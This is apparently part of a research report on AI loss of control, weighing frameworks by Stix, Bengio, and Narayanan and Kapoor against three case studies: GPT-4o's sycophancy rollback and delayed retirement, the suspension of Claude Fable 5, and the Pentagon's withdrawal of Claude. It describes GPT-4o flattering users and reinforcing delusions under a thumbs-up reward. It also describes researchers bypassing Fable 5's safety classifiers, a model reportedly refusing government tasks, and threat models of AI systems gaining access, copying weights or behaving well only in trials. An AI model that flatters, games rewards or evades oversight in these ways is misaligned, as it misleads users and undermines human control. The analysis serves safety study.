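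Researchers still use these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, traces affordances to work by Gaver in 1991 and defines capabilities as the actions an agent can carry out with the tools it has, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. Two people can therefore agree that "capabilities" should decide how strictly to govern a system, while one means what the trained model can do alone and the other means what it can do with its tools.

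### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues do not expect their restrictions to last. They predict that as AI systems improve, firms and governments will give the systems more access in more sensitive places. Eventually, they expect, some system will have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, or will be able to get that access for itself. They call this a state of vulnerability and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.

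The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, in which a system breaks down without having the wrong aims. For example, when users asked some of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models about an odd string of letters that had been very rare in training, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. So even a complete solution to misalignment would leave some risk.

Apollo Research argues that once society is in a state of vulnerability, it can avoid a loss of control only if the systems concerned work without a serious fault for as long as they are in service. Nobody could prove in advance that they will, because people usually discover this kind of malfunction only when it occurs. The proposal therefore concludes that planners should assume a loss of control will come and treat every deployment as "a roll of the dice".

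Whether a loss of control is inevitable depends on how likely it is each year, which Stix and colleagues don't estimate. Suppose the chance were 1% every year. The total risk would reach about 10% after ten years and 63% after a century. But if the chance started at 1% and halved each year as safeguards improved, the total risk would never exceed about 2%. A loss of control is therefore inevitable only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that strong safeguards could, at least in theory, hold off a loss of control indefinitely.

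Part of the conclusion is also true by definition, because a state of vulnerability is one in which a suitable fault is enough to cause a loss of control. Most faults are not suitable. The models' strange answer about the word "distribute" harmed nobody, and a dangerous malfunction would have to keep going or spread faster than people could respond. The important claim is that society will enter this state, and it rests on forecasts about AI progress and competition. The step from "nobody can prove it safe" to "assume it is unsafe" relies on the precautionary principle, which is a sensible rule for planners but not evidence about how likely a loss of control is.

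One part of the argument still holds despite these objections. Upgrading the model, adding a permission or moving the system to a new use changes the risk, so a good record before the change is weak evidence of safety after it. This supports the recommendation to repeat the assessment each time.

Stix and colleagues describe a separate route to a state of vulnerability, in which a very capable system could talk people into granting it permissions or break through the limits on its access. Their view of such a system is close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. The two groups differ about the years before anyone builds one, when Stix and colleagues think deployers can still decide how much harm a fault could do. In late 2025, they took the expert consensus to be that existing systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reached the same judgment in February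 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Deployment in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues give deployment a similar role. In their account, a loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. If all three are necessary, removing any one of them would prevent a loss of control. Limits on access would then work even against a capable and misaligned system, as long as the limits held.

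They judge an environment by its criticality, meaning the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, and by the AI's access and permissions. A customer service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing may run on the same model, but only the agent has the opportunity to create new computing resources or copy its own weights elsewhere. These headings nearly match those of the DAP framework, but the match is weak as independent confirmation because Stix was in the report's writing group.

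Bengio and colleagues confine this analysis to active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human oversight. They cover passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, partly in a separate chapter on human autonomy. Stix and colleagues also leave out gradual human disempowerment because its outcomes are so uncertain. Both analyses are therefore least useful for understanding passive persistence, where a faulty system stays in use because people cannot manage without it.

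### A calmer view of the same variables

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also think that power and deployment matter more than intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually while people remained in charge. They argue that the danger lies in power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that greater intelligence does not automatically give a system more of it. They expect people to keep control by limiting AI systems' power with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, the principle behind removing the email agent's permission to delete.

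They also expect organisations to hand over important work slowly. A firm will usually try a system on minor tasks first, and a system that misreads its instructions badly enough to be dangerous should fail at some of those. This is a good reason to expect people to catch that kind of misalignment early. It is a weaker reason to expect them to catch a system that can tell a trial from real use and behaves well only in the trial.

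Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, including an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour much the same restrictions. But Stix and colleagues expect firms to loosen the restrictions as systems improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to loosen them only as systems prove reliable.

### Whether competition will undo the restrictions

A firm whose agent only drafts emails may lose customers to a rival whose agent also sends them. Stix and colleagues raise this problem themselves, predicting that even firms that start out careful will grant wider permissions to make more money. Bengio and colleagues add that deployers may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. If they are right, the restrictions will be weakest on the most capable systems, because firms gain most from giving those systems wider permissions.

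Narayanan and Kapoor reply that carelessness is expensive too. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fared worse than more careful ones. Their reply is convincing where the firm pays for its own failures or a regulator is watching, but less so for the email agent, which could leak the secrets of people who never chose to use it and may never learn how the leak happened.

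Regulation could reduce the pressure by binding every competitor at once. Stix and colleagues recommend that governments make the DAP analysis a standard part of AI risk assessment, especially in critical infrastructure, defence and AI research. Sharkey and colleagues propose an audit before a firm widens an AI system's affordances. This would serve the same purpose, since a firm could no longer loosen its restrictions without outsiders knowing.

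Competition also undermines capability thresholds, as Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause showed. A firm gives up far less by withholding one permission from one product than by stopping training of its next model, so it should find the restriction easier to keep. Firms can also tighten permissions quickly when they want to, as OpenAI did across its research systems in August 2026, though its agents had already broken into another company by then.

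## The rollback and the delayed retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). It is a modest model by the standards of 2026. OpenAI never published its weights, so the company could cut off access whenever it chose. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a faulty update to the model within five days. But when it tried to retire the model that August, it gave way to protests and took another six months to remove it from ChatGPT.

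### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT then flattered users so heavily that some on X and Reddit began baiting it. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, it replied that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

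OpenAI's early explanation was that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their approval was an imperfect substitute for OpenAI's real aim. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Its published rules for its models discourage flattery, so the behaviour was a form of misalignment, though an undramatic one.

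Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model. None of the tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test and trial results. This was a detection failure in which some people noticed a symptom and the people in charge did not take it seriously enough. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it mostly measured whether people liked the answers, which the new score also rewarded.

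OpenAI monitored usage and feedback after the release, and by Sunday it was convinced that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, and did so over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Detection took about three days, the decision less than one, and withdrawal about one more. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but all their conversations ran through OpenAI's service, so the company could replace the model for everyone.

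The fault was also unusually conspicuous. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted the blogger Willison (2025) about it. But the restored March version was still sycophantic, according to the Journal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and that the April update had made this much worse. Those conversations were private, so strangers could not spot the problem and joke about it. OpenAI corrected the conspicuous form of the fault in five days, but the quieter form continued for months.

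### Withdrawn in August, back within days

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Large business customers and developers who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept access, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

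It is unclear how much safety motivated the withdrawal. OpenAI removed several other models on the same day, which looks like simplifying its product line. But it also said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and the press was already reporting on users with delusions.

Thousands of users protested within hours. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). OpenAI then tried to limit the harm without withdrawing the model. From September, OpenAI could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. In a public Q&A in late October, Altman described GPT-4o as "a model that was causing some users harm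 that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that it was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Its stated reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered similar warmth, and the announcement did not mention harm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that, in internal meetings, officials had also said the company found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. That account is second-hand, but it fits what Altman had said in October.

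Access did not end everywhere on 13 February. The table combines dates from two editions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* list and from its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Way of using GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a paid plan | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT with a paid plan | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version closest to ChatGPT's own | 17 February 2026 |
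| Customised chatbots on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, original version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

The GPT-4o versions that lasted longest in the API are older than the one people had used in ChatGPT. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of that later version, so users who moved to the API after 17 February got a 2024 version.

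### The people who would not switch

Though small, the 0.1% figure could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people, as the Journal pointed out. It was low partly because of OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI had already moved most people off GPT-4o by changing the default model in August. By the time of the figure, only users paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat. The remaining users were probably among the most attached, so if the danger lay in attachment, the correction had missed many of the people who needed it most.

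More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) gives the fullest account of users' reasons during the first protest. Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the poster had built work or creative projects around the model. About 27% expressed relational attachment, meaning that the poster saw the model as a friend, partner or source of comfort. Some posts expressed both.

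Instrumental users can switch once another model does the job well enough, but relational users may not accept any substitute. One person had named their chatbot Rui and wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". GPT-5's greater ability did not matter to that person, since any other model would have been someone else. A dispatch office needs a fallback that can dispatch, but it is hard to say what fallback would work for a user attached to one particular model.

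Lai also found that how OpenAI made the change mattered. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not clearly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest language, such as "forced", 52% made such demands, though the sample is too small to prove much. These are correlations among people who chose to post under a protest hashtag. They help explain the protest but don't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model.

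Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and has so far checked its reliability on only one of the main sorting tasks. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said that no alternative was equivalent. Despite the six-month delay and warmer replacement models, posting peaked around the February retirement, well above its August level. OpenAI had given in to the August protest, but this time it went ahead with the retirement.

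GPT-4o did not argue for its own survival or copy itself anywhere, so it persisted passively rather than resisting retirement. But its fault helped make it harder to correct. OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred, and the resulting warmth and agreeableness made people want to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

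GPT-4o's skill at conversation contributed to the delay, along with its wide deployment. A clumsier chatbot with just as many users would have won fewer defenders. That skill is a fairly ordinary ability, however, and far from the strategic cunning that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

### The alleged harms

In early 2026, a California judge combined lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had died by suicide, attempted it or suffered breakdowns, and one who had killed someone else. The Journal counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counted 12. The plaintiffs' motion described eight, of which five concerned deaths and two involved teenagers (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By June 2026, the group had grown to at least 18 cases (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market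 Without Proper Testing*). Florida sued OpenAI the same month, and eight other states followed in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the suit could proceed alongside a related state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not address whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

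The Human Line Project, a victims' support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o. This is limited evidence that GPT-4o was more harmful than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for well over a year and would account for most cases even if it were no worse.

Some users describe the opposite experience. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A former family therapist warned that removing it might lead to suicides. Nobody has weighed these effects against each other, so OpenAI had to decide without knowing whether a sudden withdrawal would do more harm than a slow one.

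### Loss of control or a choice

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most of ChatGPT in a day, so it never lost the ability to shut the model down. Almost all of the delay was spent deciding, with 175 days between the first withdrawal and the final announcement. OpenAI chose to keep the model, probably in part because paying customers were angry and because it was genuinely concerned for people who relied on it.

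The Journal's phrase "difficult to contain" suggests a more limited problem. OpenAI could stop the model, but its officials reportedly said it struggled to make the model safe while keeping it running. This counts as a loss of control only under a broad definition that Stix and colleagues reject, which would also cover most chatbots. Soelberg's relatives had even less control than OpenAI, since they had no say over which model he talked to.

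The delay in retiring GPT-4o was an intervention failure even if OpenAI chose it, because the company kept the model available for more than three months after Altman had publicly acknowledged the harm. A gradual withdrawal could be justified as a kindness to attached users, but then OpenAI should have set an end date in August. Instead, it left the date open and later gave two weeks' notice.

### If the harm had been faster

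If the harm had become irreversible 30 days after it began, the April correction would have finished 25 days early, while the retirement would have been months late. With a three-day deadline, even the April correction would have been too late, because detection alone took about three days.

However, OpenAI might have decided much sooner in a faster crisis. In 2025, the harm was slow, disputed and private, while the protest was immediate and public. If GPT-4o had been giving out instructions for a dangerous pathogen, few people would have signed a petition to keep it, and OpenAI would have had little reason to listen to them. OpenAI's rules for retiring models in the API already allow shorter notice when safety requires it. The risk is in cases where the harm is fast but the evidence is unclear, because OpenAI would then face the same argument with less time to settle it.

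If the problem were a pathogen recipe, OpenAI would also have to withdraw everything listed in the table at once, rather than leave older versions in the API for another eleven months. It would have to refuse the dedicated capacity it sometimes sells to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

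## Two withdrawals of Claude models in 2026

OpenAI put off retiring GPT-4o because users objected. In 2026, the Pentagon was slow to give up Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, even though its own leaders wanted to stop using it. On 27 February, the Trump administration gave the Pentagon six months to stop. On 5 October, about 220 days later, it announced that it had done so. In June, the same administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone within hours.

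Both withdrawals involved the same company's models and followed orders from the same government. One system was new to its users, while the other had spread through a large institution. Comparing them gives only limited evidence of how much deployment matters, because the cases also differ in other ways.

### Fable 5 switched off within hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The company said it was more capable than all its earlier releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. To keep the public from using Fable 5 for hacking, Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. As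 a margin for error, it set them to block many harmless requests too.

Researchers at Amazon got round these safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it.

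The government took the bypass more seriously. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "Is-Informed Letter" from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

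People on the two sides disagree about whether the letter was necessary. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls to Anthropic said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to the company replied that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix a problem.

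The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Lawfare called the practical effect a "global kill switch". Within hours, Claude's landing page showed Fable 5 as unavailable, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic said it would comply but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. The large number of users did not slow the withdrawal. Like GPT-4o, the model ran only where its developer could cut off access, through Anthropic's own service and three cloud companies.

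Officials also didn't have to convince Anthropic that the fault was serious. They believed the report and had the legal power to act on it, so Anthropic's doubts caused no delay, whereas the dental firm had to believe the dentist before anything happened. But a government can use the same power on weak evidence. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

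The withdrawal was also broader than the order. Lutnick had restricted foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no tool for separating the two groups. A developer that can only switch a model off for everyone will lose more with each correction, and may hesitate longer when no government is forcing it to act.

### The fallback and the cost to customers

Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so customers could switch to a less capable one, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which left customers little time to build anything around it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the effects still went beyond foreign users, because businesses that had connected a restricted model to internal tools or AI agents might have to control which employees and automated systems could send it requests. Anthropic apologised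 for the disruption but gave no estimate of what it had cost customers.

The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said that officials had re-evaluated the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension that McCann (2026) counted as 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

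Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and said the classifier worked in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model, so the correction restricted Fable 5 without retraining it. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

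Fable 5 came back after its developer had satisfied the government, whereas GPT-4o came back because its users protested. Training a classifier worked for Fable 5 because Anthropic knew which behaviour it wanted to block. This method would work less well against misalignment, because the developer of a model that had learned an unwanted aim would have to predict the many ways the model might pursue it.

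The dispute also showed that there was no shared standard for deciding when a bypass is serious enough to withdraw a model. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could speed up decisions in a real emergency if companies and officials accept the same evidence when scoring a bypass.

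### How Claude became part of the Pentagon's work

Claude was the first AI model that the military approved for its classified networks. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and officials quickly adopted the model, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called these "narrow exceptions" and told CBS News that the company had no evidence that either restriction had affected the military's work. The Pentagon replied that laws and its own policies already limited both uses, and insisted on access for all lawful purposes.

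Before talks failed, a senior Pentagon official predicted that removing Claude would be very painful (Fortune, February 2026). On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to comply (Fortune, March 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The formal designation followed in early March and barred defence contractors from using Claude in military work.

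The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order. Claude was already in use inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images, drone footage and other data. According to a BBC report in MyJoyOnline, the system then passed the data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

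### What slowed the Pentagon

Palantir could not simply substitute another model for Claude in Maven, because it had built many of the prompts and automated workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon had created AI agents to sift through large amounts of data and expected to lose them in the move.

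Any replacement then needed approval for classified or military networks. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor gave no figure more specific than months. The Pentagon announced that it had finished the replacement in a little over seven months, so Saunders' estimate was too high for this case, unless the department sped up its procedures or left some uses in place. His figure is one person's estimate, not a measurement of how long it takes to change models.

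Staff also chose to go slowly. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still creating workflows with Claude. Others prepared to return to Claude because they expected Anthropic and the government to settle. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay for the same reason. People often put little effort into carrying out a decision that they think their superiors may soon reverse, so this uncertainty lengthens withdrawal time.

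Most staff did comply, and one official said that people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel. The Pentagon therefore had a fallback from the start, but it was slow. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, later said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Assuming ten eight-hour working days, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the software, and he was speaking of AI in general, not only Claude, but even a far smaller difference would make commanders reluctant to return to manual work during a war.

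The war probably made a sudden stop harder to accept. It may also have given officials a reason to find replacements quickly, so its effect on the total delay is unclear.

The Pentagon faced these obstacles because it had no second supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Fable 5 customers could switch to Opus 4.8 because the order affecting them covered only two models, but the Pentagon's order covered everything from Anthropic, so it could not switch to another Claude model. The department had to build the replacement while the service was running, as telecoms operators do when a government orders them to remove a distrusted supplier's equipment.

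Its staff disagree about how good the replacement is. In March, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. In September, Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a personal Claude subscription at home matched four hours on government systems. That official was complaining mainly about GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform where staff could not build agents, so the remark does not contradict Michael's claim about Maven.

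### Conflicting accounts of when Claude was gone

The 220 days run from the order to an announcement, and people with knowledge of the work disagree about what happened in between. On 8 June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows (Fortune, 2026). On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Michael put the figure at about 90% and said all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

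If Maven moved after the tests in early June, it could have done so by July, and "months ago" would be accurate, if generous. But several people, including former defence officials and contractors, told the BBC that the department had used Claude for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran as recently as the last days of September or the first days of October. They also described Claude as part of Maven.

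These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Michael estimated that a tenth of the work remained in September, so the use of Claude late that month is consistent with his account. The disagreement is about Maven. The BBC's sources said Claude had been used the previous week, but the report is less precise about when it was used inside Maven, and one source was describing a demonstration from earlier in the year. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, thought the delay showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". She based this on the announcement and on how deeply Palantir had integrated Claude, which are reasonable evidence of difficulty but do not establish a date.

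Everyone involved had a reason to slant their account. Michael was defending his department's policy, and many of the people who spoke anonymously to reporters thought the policy foolish. Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. He also said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. His claim of no operational impact is hard to reconcile with the official's account of staff returning to Excel in March, unless Sankar meant only the final change inside Maven.

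The announcement may overstate how completely the department stopped. A spokesperson told MeriTalk in October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If the department had stopped completely, he could have said no. The 220 days are therefore the best available figure for the end of military use, but Maven may have finished earlier and some other uses may have continued.

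### The court rulings

The lawsuits gave people who hoped to keep Claude a reason to wait. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August, six months after the order, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. The Pentagon announced the end of its use of Claude ten days later, but the ruling probably did not set the timetable, because Michael had already promised to finish the withdrawal by the end of September.

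The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic's software was a risk because the company could manipulate it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, once it was running. The court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, push updates. It also cited occasions when the model had supposedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later resolved those issues.

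The judges treated a developer's power to update a model as a danger, but the same power lets the developer repair it. If the government's revised position is right, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off on classified networks as it switched off Fable 5, and a repair would have needed the Pentagon's cooperation. A military has good reasons not to let a supplier change its software during a war, but if it shuts the supplier out, it has to notice faults and apply fixes itself.

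On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers. The company estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing.

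### Weighing the two withdrawals

Fable 5 was probably at least as capable as the models the Pentagon started with, yet Anthropic withdrew it thousands of times faster. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more capable systems were harder to withdraw, but the cases differ in almost everything that could affect speed.

| | Fable 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What the order covered | Two models | All Anthropic products |
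| Time in use before the order | 3 days | Since 2024 |
| Time allowed | None | Six months |
| Time taken | Hours | About 220 days |
| Who had to do the work | Anthropic | Pentagon staff and contractors |
| Pressure to comply | Criminal and civil penalties | Orders from superiors |
| Alternative at the start | Other Claude models, already running | Manual work, and rival models that still needed testing or approval |

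Only some of these differences concern deployment. An organisation given six months will usually take most of that time, so much of the gap in how long the withdrawals took reflects their different deadlines. The fairest measure of the Pentagon's difficulty is the 39 days by which it overran its own deadline, though some of that delay came from staff who deliberately worked slowly.

The Pentagon also chose a phase-out. Hegseth had the authority to order an immediate stop, and the people who spoke to Reuters and the BBC described lost productivity, rebuilding and paperwork, not a system that nobody could turn off. Nobody tested whether an immediate stop was feasible in the first week of a war. It would have slowed analysis just as demand for it rose. Deep integration thus made switching Claude off more disruptive, and the administration chose to avoid the disruption of an immediate stop. As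 with GPT-4o, a more serious fault, such as Claude falsifying intelligence, might have changed that decision within a day.

Neither order concerned misalignment, because in each case somebody wanted the disputed behaviour. The Amazon researchers got what they asked for from Fable 5, and only the developer and the government objected. At the Pentagon, the users objected to limits that the developer had intended. Michael's complaint that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model", reported in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, sounds closer to misalignment. He also worried that a rogue developer might poison a model to make it useless to the military. But he feared that the model would follow its developer's wishes too faithfully.

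Neither model resisted withdrawal. Claude stayed in use at the Pentagon because people wanted it or had not finished replacing it, which is passive persistence. These two cases therefore cannot test Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is about systems that would fight their own withdrawal.

Ability mattered in a more ordinary way. Military users resisted the change partly because they thought Claude was better than its rivals, and pressure to keep a model grows with its lead over the alternatives. The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos models, which a BBC source said Pentagon employees used throughout the dispute. In May, Michael called Mythos a separate national security matter because it was good at finding and patching software flaws, so officials treated an especially capable model as an exception to their own ban. The use of Mythos also means that the models in the Pentagon case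 were not all older and weaker, and nobody can say how much capability differed between the two cases.

### What a cleaner comparison would need

A better test would compare organisations that depend to different degrees on the same model, with the same fault, order and deadline. The Pentagon could supply something close to this from its records. For each workflow, officials would need to know which model it ran on, whether a tested replacement existed, what certification the replacement needed, and when the workflow stopped using Claude. Researchers could then compare deeply integrated workflows with simple ones that ran on the same version of Claude.

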